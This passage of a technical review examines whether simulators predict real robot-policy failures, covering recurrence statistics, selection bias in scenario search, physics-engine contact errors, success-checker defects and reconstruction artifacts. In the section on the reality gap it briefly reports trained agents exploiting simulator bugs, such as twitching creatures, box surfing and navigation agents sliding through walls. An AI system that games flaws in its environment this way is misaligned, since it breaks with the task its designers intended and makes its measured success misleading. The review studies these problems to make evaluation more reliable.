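For the VLA Galaxea 0.5, this is (29 + 15 + 21 − 45) ÷ 2 = 10. The pooled result, 89 recurrences among 99 simulated failures, came up earlier. Broken down by system, it looks like this:

| System | Simulated failures | Recurred on the arm | Range allowed by totals | Real failure rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 7 | 6 (86%) | 0 to 7 | 36% | 2.4 |
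| Galaxea 0.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 0 to 15 | 47% | 1.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 | 17 (85%) | 9 to 20 | 76% | 1.1 |
| π0.5 | 23 | 22 (96%) | 15 to 23 | 82% | 1.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 34 | 34 (100%) | 27 to 34 | 84% | 1.2 |

The success totals for the two best systems are consistent with any reproduction rate from 0% to 100%, but MolmoAct2's totals alone imply a rate of at least 79%, even if the simulator had assigned its failures to layouts at random.

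Random assignment also gives a fairer baseline than the pooled failure rate. If simulated failures didn't help predict which layouts cause real failures, each system would fail on those layouts at its ordinary real failure rate, and about 72 of the 99 simulated failures would recur. In fact 89 recurred, 1.2 times as many. The rest of the pooled lift of 1.4 came from differences between the systems, which a ranking already measures.

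The share of layouts with matching outcomes, which ranged from 56% to 91%, is a poor substitute for the reproduction rate. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest agreement, yet 17 of its 20 simulated failures recurred on the real arm. Its agreement was low because it also failed on the real arm in 17 layouts where it had succeeded in simulation. Over all five systems, real failures that the simulation missed outnumbered simulated failures that did not recur. This is fairly reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust a simulated failure, but it makes a clean simulated run weaker evidence of safety.

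The simulator ranked the five policies perfectly overall, but not on every task. When putting one object in a bin, MolmoAct2 was the worst of the five in simulation, with 5 successes in 9 attempts. On the real arm it again succeeded 5 times, while π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded 3 times, even though GR00T had succeeded in all 9 simulated attempts. Nine attempts are too few to establish a new order, but a single error in the simulated physics, such as the overweight bin, can hurt one policy much more than another without changing the overall order.

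Hickok's comparison of two separately trained policies, one real and one simulated, also shows less agreement on single episodes than on success rates. It covers 906 pairs of episodes in 15 combinations of task and object novelty. Success rates correlate at 0.86 across the 15 combinations, so the simulator is a good guide to which kinds of episode are hard. In the task of placing one object next to another, however, the simulated policy failed 133 times, and the real policy failed in 68 of the matching episodes, or 51%. The real policy failed in 52% of all episodes of that task, so a simulated failure did not make a real failure more likely. Differences in training and object positions explain some of this mismatch, which the 0.86 correlation does not reveal.

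### A high correlation with a false alarm inside it

Researchers can also compute correlations across tasks instead of policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks and reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. The wording suggests that each data point is that one model's pair of scores on a different task. If so, the correlation measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that model, and doesn't measure how well it ranks models.

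The company tuned the simulated arms until they followed recorded commands to within millimeters of the real ones. That removes one source of false failures, but even when a simulated arm follows its path perfectly, the simulated friction can be wrong when the arm touches something.

A simulator with a correlation of this size can still produce a complete false alarm. In a hypothetical set of 20 tasks, simulated and real success rates agree exactly on 19, at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 95%. On the last task, the policy succeeds 70% of the time on hardware and never in simulation. The correlation over all 20 is still 0.85. A search for the lowest simulated success rate would return that last task first, since no other task scores 0%. Such a search selects extreme scores, where a simulator's worst errors collect, so the predictions it returns can be much less accurate than the simulator's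 average prediction.

Reconstruction-based benchmarks such as SimFoundry and evaluations inside video world models often report the same kinds of correlation, so the same caution applies.

### Does the simulator exaggerate the right difficulties?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators by the kind of change that makes a policy fail, which is more specific than an overall score but less specific than a single scene. Five VLAs attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: a different appearance (such as lighting or blur), a reworded instruction, a new layout and unfamiliar objects. Each combination of policy, task and change got 20 rollouts in simulation and 5 on real hardware, for totals of 11,800 and 1,115 respectively.

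For each policy, the study then computes how damaging each kind of change is compared with the others:

sensitivity = (best success − success under this change) ÷ (best success − worst success)

Best and worst are a policy's highest and lowest success rates across the kinds of change. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with a new appearance, 70% with a reworded instruction, 50% with a new layout and 30% with unfamiliar objects has sensitivities of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The table gives averages over the five policies, along with the ranking measures.

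| | Appearance | Instruction | Layout | Unfamiliar objects | Average Pearson | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The original SIMPLER work used other robots and policies, so SIMPLER's weak result here does not refute it. The result means that a simulator validated on one setup needs to be validated again on the next. SIMPLER's sensitivities also cover three kinds of change instead of four, so they are not directly comparable with the other rows.

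VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the instruction changed and nearly perfectly when the layout changed, with an MMRV of 0.016. But layout changes had an average sensitivity of exactly 1, which means they were the most damaging change for all five policies in this simulator. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the most damaging change for every policy. A search in VLA-Arena that could vary both would therefore favor layout changes and probably neglect the robot's biggest weakness. The study used each simulator's own set of unfamiliar objects, so VLA-Arena may simply have easier ones, but a team relying on the search would have the same problem either way.

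The study concludes that simulators that rank policies well also produce realistic failures. Its evidence is a plot with three points, one per simulator, and VLA-Arena shows how weakly ranking accuracy and realistic failures can be related.

In another of its experiments, however, the team replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, collecting a little training data for each. The policies' success rates changed with the object, but their ranking stayed the same. The team takes this as a sign that small mismatches between simulated and real tasks do little harm. That is right for ranking policies, but the result is a reason for caution when predicting failures, because a ranking that stays the same when the object changes cannot show which objects a policy fails with.

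Sensitivity is also limited because dividing by the range removes the size of the effect. A policy that falls from 80% to 78% gets the same scores of 0 and 1 as one that falls from 80% to 10%. With five real rollouts per combination, a measured success rate can only be a multiple of 20%, which is too coarse to confirm a failure in any single task.

Training the policies in the simulator on ten demonstrations per task improved the agreement, reducing REALM's average MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015 and the average error in sensitivity from 0.110 to 0.041. With 20 demonstrations, the sensitivities matched the real robot less well than with no extra training. The study suggests that the policies may have begun to memorize the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as a reworded instruction. Additional training also changes the policy's weights, so unless the team deploys the retrained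 version, scenario search tests a different policy from the one on the robot.

### Unsafe behavior that recurs at a different rate

Success is also a coarse measure, because a robot can put a bowl in the right place and knock over a glass on the way. *MANIGUARD* scores safety separately from success, using written rules such as never toppling an object. In simulation, a program checks the rules at every step against the simulated positions and contacts. A violation remains recorded even if the robot later finishes the task.

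The hardware comparison of ordinary and altered scenes covers three policies and two tasks, which makes twelve cells. One task is to take an object out of a crowd of tableware, and the other is to open a drawer without upsetting anything in its path. Each cell has 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts, 720 in all. The correlations over the twelve cells are:

| Measured rate | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
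| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without a violation | 0.88 |
| Safety violations | 0.09 |

Simulation and hardware ranked the three policies the same way by success without a violation in all four combinations of task and condition. When the policies were compared by violations alone, simulation ranked one policy clearly above another in six comparisons. The hardware results matched that order in two of the six, compared with the three expected by chance.

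The contrast is too large to be an accident of the small sample of twelve cells. If the cells were independent, the 95% intervals would be 0.70 to 0.97 for task success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations. The cells share policies and scenes, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

One of the policies, GR00T N1.6, opened the drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real arm. The simulator therefore revealed a real failure mode, but its estimate of how often the failure happens was useless.

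This could have several causes. A person judged the real rollouts and may have missed brief contacts that the program judging the simulated rollouts would record. Counts of rare events also vary by chance. If the true violation rate is 10%, 30 rollouts will usually contain zero to six violations.

The violation rate also mixes two quantities:

violation rate = share of rollouts in which the robot touches a task object × violation rate among those rollouts

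A policy's violation rate depends on how often it touches objects and how often it violates the rules once it does. After additional training, the policy π0 violated the rules in 23.8% of simulated rollouts, up from 16.7%, because it touched objects more often, even though it had become safer after contact. If a policy reaches objects more reliably in simulation than on hardware, its overall violation rates will differ even if its violation rate after contact is the same in both. Publishing the two factors separately for the real robot would show how much of the mismatch comes from differences in how often the policy touches objects.

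### What a study needs to publish

Each measure is good for a different decision, and most of them need more data than a table of success rates.

| Question | Measure | Data needed from both settings |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is better? | MMRV | success rates of several policies |
| Do success rates rise and fall together? | Pearson correlation | success rates of several policies or tasks |
| Which kind of change hurts most? | sensitivity | success rates for each kind of change |
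| Does a simulated failure recur? | reproduction rate and lift | outcomes in the same scenarios |
| Does it recur for the same reason? | share of matching failure modes | a failure label for each rollout |
| How often will it happen? | difference in failure rates | repeated rollouts of each scenario |

A reproduction rate requires at least four counts per policy: scenarios attempted in both settings, failures in simulation, failures on hardware, and scenarios where the outcomes agreed. Hickok published these counts, which made the recurrence table above possible. The policy's weights must also be identical in both settings, and the scenarios must correspond one to one, which rules out the comparison by Cui and colleagues. *MANIGUARD* matches its real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately and compares rates per cell, so its data can show whether one cell is riskier than another but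 not whether a particular simulated failure recurred on hardware.

Even the four numbers do not distinguish a scenario that always fails from one that failed once by chance, or show whether the robot dropped the object or went to the wrong one. X Square Robot's benchmark already records some of this information in simulation by breaking each task into stages and logging which stage failed, when and why. An operator could note the same stages during a real rollout.

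The simplest solution is to publish a file with one line per rollout, listing the scenario, policy, setting, outcome and failure mode, and to explain how the team chose the scenarios. For Hickok's five systems, the file would have 450 lines.

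## Does search exploit errors in the physics engine?

In theory, search does exploit errors in the physics engine, and audits of simulated benchmarks have found that physics errors cause a large share of failures on some tasks. No published study appears to have counted how many of the failures found by scenario search come from such errors.

### Picking the worst of 1,000 scores

A search that keeps the worst-looking scenario out of many will favor scenarios that are truly hard for the policy. It will also favor scenarios that the simulator makes look harder than they are. To see how much of each it picks, let t be a scenario's true severity, measured on any scale where higher is worse, and let e be the simulator's error. The search only has their sum:

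y = t + e

Suppose t and e are independent, both average zero, and both follow a normal distribution, with variances σₜ² and σₑ². The best prediction of t from y is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of t and y divided by the variance of y. Because e is independent of t, the covariance is just σₜ², so

average true severity at score y = y × σₜ² ÷ (σₜ² + σₑ²)

With equal variances, the slope is one half. If true severity has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-scoring scenario scores on average 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 units above the mean. Its true severity averages only half that, or 2.3 units above the mean. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

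| Spread of the error, relative to true severity | Scenarios searched | Apparent severity of the worst | Its average true severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| equal | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| equal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| equal | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| double | 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

All of these searches are of some use. Scenarios picked at random have an average severity of zero, and one at 2.3 is among the hardest 1% or so. A longer search finds harder scenarios, but the exaggeration also grows. Fresh rollouts don't reduce it, because e is simulator bias, not sampling error.

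The result is much worse if the errors are rare and huge. Suppose the simulator is perfect in 990 of the 1,000 scenarios, and in the other ten a physics fault adds 10 units of severity. The error variance and the correlation between simulated and true severity (about 0.71) are almost the same as in the equal-variance case. But the ten worst scores all come from the fault, and those ten scenarios are on average no harder than the others. With normally distributed errors, the ten worst would have an average true severity of 1.9. If the chance of an error falls off only as a power of its size, a longer search can even make the result worse, because error makes up a growing share of the top scores.

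Assuming independence is probably optimistic too, because hard manipulation scenarios tend to involve tight or fast contact, where physics engines are least accurate.

The same effect occurs in policy training, where *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it simulation optimization bias. The policy that scores best in simulation will on average look better than it is, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero. Scenario search looks for the lowest scores instead, so the worst scenario it finds will on average look worse than it is.

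### Twitching creatures and sliding robots

Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation ran into this problem early and called it the reality gap. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measurements from the real machine. They evolved neural networks in it to avoid obstacles and seek light. The networks behaved similarly on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

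Other simulators had more errors for evolution to exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from researchers. One simulator moved bodies with the Euler method, which assumes that velocity stays constant during each time step. This worked for ordinary motion, but errors built up at high speed, and some creatures evolved to move by rapidly twitching small body parts. In another case, the simulator used a larger time step for creatures with very few cells. They sank into the ground between steps, the collision code pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved them along.

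*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later example in which trained agents played hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. After the designers fixed one bug, the agents found others. The seeking team eventually learned to get past the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes.

The clearest case involving real robots comes from indoor navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested nine navigation models in the Habitat simulator and on a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between their simulated and real success rates. The correlation was low partly because the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. Trained agents used this to take shortcuts that seemed to pass through walls, but the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Simulated results predicted real ones better after the researchers turned sliding off.

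In all these cases, optimization found errors that helped the agent. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined this effect in neural networks trained to imitate a walking robot's dynamics from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which was a fall. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes outside them.

A search for failures has the opposite goal, so it favors errors that hurt the policy. The history is good evidence that a strong optimizer will find a simulator's errors, but it provides little information about how many harmful ones exist.

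### A can that leaves its basket at 22 meters per second

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one harmful error to a single constant in a physics engine. Their tool, SimuGuard, records a simulated benchmark at every physics step. They mostly studied RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on NVIDIA's PhysX engine.

In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the jump happens between two camera frames.

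SimuGuard looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 meters per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in one step. Gravity alone would change its velocity by about 0.04 meters per second in that step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimeters and either fly freely or keep hitting its container violently.

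Dropped objects can also move fast after a contact, so SimuGuard compares the object's peak speed with the speed of free fall,

free-fall speed = √(2 × g × height dropped)

and keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. After a drop of 10 centimeters, for example, the object would have to exceed 2.1 meters per second. A last check discards objects that were riding along with something the robot pushed, such as bread in a shoved basket.

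Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, but none of 20 difficult clips that had no confirmed event. The detector did worse on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where fewer than a third of the flags were real, so a person still has to check its flags.

To show that an ejection caused a failure, the team needed to rerun the same attempt without the ejection. PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching, so SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats every recorded motor command from the beginning. All 96 failures the team replayed this way matched their recordings in every recorded value.

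SimuGuard can then rerun the episode and change one setting 0.1 seconds before the ejection, so everything before the change stays identical. The most effective engine setting limits how fast PhysX can push overlapping bodies apart. With a limit of 1 meter per second, 18 of the 21 failed episodes that involved a can and an ejection passed the benchmark's own success check. Making the can ten times heavier led 14 to pass, and giving the contact solver more iterations led 12 to pass.

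### The constant behind the false contact

PhysX treats the can and the basket as clusters of convex pieces. To find the distance between two pieces, it uses the GJK algorithm, which closes in on their nearest points through a series of small triangles. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in meters. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so this rule discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimeters, whatever its shape. The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall can produce such triangles.

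The algorithm then stops early with the wrong nearest points, and PhysX can measure from the far side of a piece. When it does, it adds the piece's thickness to the real gap and reports the sum as an overlap. In the can episodes the team traced, the two pieces were typically 15 millimeters apart. Over all the ejections in this task, the typical reported overlap was 21.5 millimeters.

PhysX removes an overlap within one step when possible. Moving 21.5 millimeters in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 meters per second.

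PhysX 5.4.0 replaced the constant with 2⁻⁴⁶. When the team recalculated 20 false contacts with the new value, all 20 disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth. The team then put the new constant into RoboTwin's engine and ran LingBot-VA again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at five container tasks, up from 89, and no attempt had an ejection. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

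A separate stress test shows how differently engines react to an overlap. The team placed the can in the basket in 300 poses, without a robot, and ran the simulation for half a second.

| Engine and setting | Poses that ejected the can | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.1 m/s |
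| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.6 m/s |
| MuJoCo, faster separation | 42% | 2.0 m/s |

The test measures only what the engine does once a can already overlaps the basket, so the 91% is not the chance that a can flies out after a robot releases it. The overlaps were real, since nearly all the poses started with the can at least 5 millimeters inside the basket's material.

The limit on separation speed is not a good permanent fix either. When the team left the limit on for whole attempts, LingBot-VA's success at putting an object in a basket fell from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20.

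### How many failures do ejections explain?

Ejections were concentrated in the five RoboTwin tasks with thin-walled containers, including stacked bowls. HyVLA in the table is a second policy. The scripted expert is RoboTwin's own program, which knows the exact position of every object.

| | Tasks | Failures | Failures with an ejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 5 container tasks | 44 | 40 (91%) |
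| LingBot-VA | 45 other tasks | 146 | 12 (8%) |
| HyVLA | 5 container tasks | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| HyVLA | 6 other tasks | 38 | 0 |
| Scripted expert | can in basket | 22 | 16 (73%) |

Ejections explain at most 91% of LingBot-VA's failures in container tasks. When the team limited the separation speed of only the ejected object for 0.3 seconds, 21 of the 40 failures turned into successes. When they limited every object until the end of the episode, 32 did, but later contacts may have changed some of those outcomes. So ejections caused between about half and three quarters of the 44 failures. The short limit changed none of the 133 outcomes in a control group without ejections.

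Ejections can also help a policy succeed, because a can that flies up sometimes lands back in the basket. Nineteen successful LingBot-VA episodes contained an ejection, and ten of these failed under the short limit. Because the two effects partly cancel, correcting both raises LingBot-VA's score on the container tasks only from 83.1% to 87.3%. Someone comparing average scores might not notice the problem, but a search that returns individual failures would still include those caused by ejections.

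RoboTwin tests a policy only in scenes where the expert has succeeded, which is meant to guarantee that the task is possible. But with the separation limit, the expert succeeded in 13 of the 16 scenes where it had failed with an ejection, so the screening removes some feasible scenes. The screening also doesn't prevent ejections when the policy runs, since most of LingBot-VA's container failures still had one. The same limitation applies to *ROBOGATE*'s scripted controller.

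The errors seem more rare and huge than normally distributed. Only 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes had an ejection, but in the can task the largest jump in speed within one step was typically 5.7 meters per second and reached 21.6. MuJoCo had far fewer and slower ejections, in 2 of 400 episodes on one benchmark and 5 of 300 on another. But in one of those episodes, MuJoCo reported that a mug was 243 millimeters deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance function put the two 1.4 millimeters apart.

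### Why the correction made no difference on RoboDojo

RoboDojo publishes real-robot results for some of the policies it tests in simulation, so Zhou and colleagues could check whether ejections explain the gap between simulated and real results. They ran eight models on seven tasks, for a total of 2,880 episodes. Removing the artifacts did not change the models' ranking, and the rank correlation with real success stayed at 0.81. They conclude that artifacts do not explain the gap in RoboDojo.

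Ejections usually make a simulator underestimate success, so they are unlikely to explain why five of the eight models had a higher success rate in simulation than on the robot, even before artifacts were removed. X-VLA, for example, succeeded 15.8% of the time in simulation and 3.3% on the robot, and removing artifacts raised the simulated rate to 16.7%.

The models were also weak. The best succeeded in about 40% of simulated attempts and most in fewer than 20%. If a policy never gets the tube to the rack, a physics error can't eject it from the rack, and removing an artifact doesn't change the outcome of an attempt that would have failed anyway. The review of flagged clips implies that about 5% of these models' failures contained a real artifact, compared with 27% for LingBot-VA over all its RoboTwin tasks. The tasks also differ, so policy strength explains only part of the gap. Still,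 as a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes while the engine's errors remain, so artifacts account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

On RoboTwin, the repair seemed to improve the ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on a real two-armed robot, and the rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.40 with the original engine to 0.97 with the repaired one. But each model made only 30 real attempts, and the top four succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of them. A few different outcomes could have changed that order, so the improvement may be partly luck.

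### Checkers that reject a finished task

Search can also find errors in the success checker, the code that decides whether the robot succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model read each task's instruction and the checker's code, then proposed situations in which the checker's result would not match the instruction. It built each situation in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker. A second model, without access to the code, judged from images whether the robot had carried out the instruction.

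The audit found 61 distinct defects across 142 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed every one. In 40 cases the checker accepted an unfinished task, which Song and colleagues call a phantom success, and in the other 21 it rejected a finished one, a silent failure.

| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

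In a silent failure, the success checker rejects an attempt that actually succeeded. A failure search would report this as a policy failure, and better physics would not prevent the false alarm. One RoboDojo checker rejects a digit 8 that has been rotated 180 degrees, even though it looks the same. A RoboTwin checker counts a cup as released only if the last gripper command was above 0.8, so an attempt that ends with a command of 0.7 fails even if the cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has moved away.

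The search misses real failures when a checker wrongly counts them as successes. Another RoboTwin checker counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper was holding the mouse 21 centimeters above it.

Song and colleagues then used both the original and the repaired checkers to score the same attempts by released policies. On RoboTwin, at most 3.9% of any policy's recorded failures turned out to be successes. On RoboDojo, the share reached 13%, but only in tasks where the audit had already found a defect.

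These averages understate the danger for search, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The original checker gave a policy called Evo-1 no credit for placing a stapler on a pad, because it rejected staplers turned a few degrees from an angle that the instruction didn't specify. The repaired checker counted most of Evo-1's attempts as successes. A search for the task with the lowest success rate would have ranked this one first or nearly first. Li and colleagues ask for verification "reliable enough to trust under search", and a low average error rate does not meet that standard.

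The physics engine contributed to some of the checker errors. In tasks such as ringing a bell, the checker accepts any contact the engine reports, and PhysX reported contacts across air gaps of up to 2 centimeters. X-VLA's success rate at ringing the bell fell from 95% to 20% once the checker required a real touch. Song and colleagues did not identify the cause of these false contacts, but they resemble the ones that threw the can out of the basket and made a good attempt fail.

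### Evidence from the searches themselves

Neither audit examined failures that a search had selected. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmarks' ordinary scenes, so their counts measure how often artifacts occur without a search for failures. The selection argument is a reason to expect a higher share of artifacts among a search's worst results, but how much higher depends on the search and the engine.

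Their experiments with the can's mass show how a search could mistake an engine error for a policy weakness. LingBot-VA succeeded in 74% of attempts with RoboTwin's 10-gram can and 96% with a 100-gram can. A search over object mass, one of the properties that *ROBOGATE* varies, could easily report that the policy has trouble with light cans. But in the repaired engine, LingBot-VA placed the 10-gram can correctly in all 20 attempts, so most of the apparent weakness came from the engine.

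Changing masses can also cause errors that the new constant does not fix. In one of the team's tests, a heavy cube landed on a light one and PhysX shot the light cube out at 63 meters per second, nearly five times the speed that free fall could explain. The two cubes really overlapped, so a better distance calculation does not prevent this error.

The shape search by Goel and colleagues is also vulnerable to contact errors, because Isaac Gym is built on PhysX too and some of the bent shapes have thin walls. The four printed shapes caused failures on real arms, but no published audit covers the shapes tested only in simulation. It is also unknown whether Isaac Gym's version of PhysX has the same fault.

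The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the checker audit, an automated search for wrong verdicts instead of policy failures. On RoboTwin, 91 of the situations it built produced the verdict that the language model had predicted. The image review rejected 59 of them, and 37 of those existed only because the program had moved objects into positions they could not physically reach, such as floating in the air. About two fifths of the search's apparent finds were therefore physically impossible. That figure doesn't apply to searches that let a policy act under normal physics, but it shows how many invalid results an unchecked search can return.

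A team could test directly, without a robot, whether search exploits physics-engine errors. It could run a detector such as SimuGuard on failures found by search and on failures from randomly chosen scenarios in the same tasks, then have people check the flagged clips. If 27% of the random failures contained an artifact, as in LingBot-VA's RoboTwin episodes, about 50 failures from each group would usually be enough to detect twice that rate among the search failures.

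## Do errors in rendering and scene reconstruction create false failures?

Errors in rendering and scene reconstruction do create false failures, and in some scenes they cause most of the failures a team sees. In one test, the policy π0 succeeded at stacking dishes in every real attempt but in only 34% of attempts in a simulated copy of the scene. In easier tasks, simulated success rates with the same reconstruction method were within a few percentage points of the real ones. A team therefore has to check each reconstruction separately, and the simplest way is to run the policy in a simulated copy of a scene where it already succeeds on the real robot.

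### From a phone video to a simulated scene

*SimFoundry* follows the usual steps for reconstructing a scene. A person films a table with a phone. The program takes the first frame, estimates the depth at each pixel, and uses an image-reading model to list the objects. It cuts out one object, fills the gap with an image-editing model, and repeats until only the table remains. A generative model then turns each cutout into a complete 3D mesh, including the sides the camera didn't capture, and another model estimates the object's position.

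The program then approximates each mesh with convex pieces for the physics engine and uses a language model to guess the object's mass and friction. Finally, it runs the physics until no objects overlap and saves their positions. The process takes about five minutes per object.

The background often comes from Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of semi-transparent colored blobs. To draw a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

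pixel color = Σᵢ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the color of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the video frames.

A robot cannot touch these blobs, so the physics engine needs separate shapes. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses the blobs only for the images. Its physics engine contains the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground plane. If a real lamp stood in the arm's way, the simulated arm would pass through it, an error that hides a real failure rather than creating a false one.

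### Floating fragments and invented tabletops

Training makes the blobs look right only from where the camera filmed. From other viewpoints, a blob that caused no visible error in the video may appear to float in front of the table. If its opacity is 0.6, 60% of the pixel's color comes from the blob and only 40% from the cup behind it.

*SimFoundry* reports that training on images alone tends to produce such floaters above plain flat surfaces, so its training also penalizes blobs at the wrong depth. Its automatic backgrounds can still contain fragments near the table that partly hide objects. For some robot experiments, *SimFoundry* replaced the blobs with an ordinary mesh, partly because the renderer cut off blobs too close to the camera. That fault would matter most for a wrist camera, which comes very close to the objects.

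In five dorm rooms, the automatically generated backgrounds differed from the real video by an average of 13% of the full brightness range per pixel. This comparison used only the filmed viewpoints, so the error is probably larger at other viewpoints.

Lighting is another weakness, because the blobs store the scene's colors as they were during the scan. Sato and colleagues scan the workspace without the movable objects and add them later. Blending blobs does not create shadows, so a simulated cup casts no shadow on the table, but a policy trained on real images may have learned to use one.

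Reconstruction can also put objects in the wrong place. In *SimFoundry*'s tests, the average position error was 6 millimeters when no object hid another and 18 millimeters when objects hid each other heavily. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object reduced these errors to 4 and 7 millimeters. A small shift often does little harm, because it changes the object's position equally in the policy's camera view and in the simulated physics, which makes the scenario slightly different but still possible.

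A mismatch between the visible shape and the contact shape is worse. If the convex pieces partly fill the opening of a mug's handle, the gripper hits something where the camera shows empty space. The team had a similar problem with a scanned tabletop whose slightly uneven mesh could let a marker roll away, and fixed it by adding an invisible flat plane.

### Why a search ends up where nobody filmed

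Since a search favors a simulator's largest errors, it tends to move the camera toward badly reconstructed views. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time on hardware from every camera angle. The video used for reconstruction covers three quarters of the angles the search can choose, and the simulation is accurate there. In the remaining quarter, floating fragments in the reconstruction make the policy fail 80% of the time in simulation.

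When angles are chosen at random, failures in the well-filmed region make up 7.5% of all rollouts (0.75 × 10%), and failures in the other region make up 20% (0.25 × 80%). So 73% of the failures come from the other region, which contains a quarter of the angles. A search that keeps only the worst angles returns only angles from that region, even though they are no harder than the rest on hardware.

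Moving the objects causes similar problems. When the program removes an object from the video, an image model generates the tabletop behind it. The reconstructed object covers this generated patch until a search slides the object aside. If the search also turns the object around, the policy sees a back that was generated by the generative model rather than captured from the real object.

Filming the scene a second time without the objects avoids the invented tabletop. *SimFoundry* offers this option, but a person has to align the background by hand, and in the dorm rooms the result matched the real video less closely than the automatic version did. It also helps to film from the full range of camera angles that the search may use, or to limit the search to the range filmed.

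### Real and simulated success rates, task by task

*SimFoundry* lists real and simulated success rates for 29 combinations of policy and task. It repeats the comparison in PolaRiS, an earlier system for testing policies in scanned scenes. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Task and policy | Real robot | *SimFoundry* | PolaRiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware, π0 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
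| Stack dishware, π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 8% |
| Store marker in drawer, π0.5 | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Cup in bowl, π0.5 | 100% | 92% | 36% |
| Marker in cup, π0.5 | 92% | 88% | 4% |
| Serve fruits, π0.5 | 72% | 80% | 28% |
| Average, three harder tasks (9 combinations) | 50% | 14% | 1% |
| Average, four simpler tasks (20 combinations) | 49% | 47% | 18% |

The protocol specifies 25 rollouts per policy and task, which cannot produce a rate of 34%, so that entry must come from a different number of rollouts or contain an error.

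On the simpler tasks, *SimFoundry*'s estimates of success were almost unbiased on average, although some were far too high and others far too low. On the harder tasks, it underestimated success by 36 points. The real robot did equally well in both groups, so weaker policies don't explain the underestimate. The harder tasks have several steps, and their policies had been trained further on 50 real demonstrations per task. *SimFoundry* suggests that small reconstruction errors can push such policies into situations unlike their training data.

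Errors also add up over several steps. Stacking the dishes takes four steps (pick up the bowl, place it, pick up the cup, place it). If each step succeeds 76% of the time, all four succeed only about 34% of the time.

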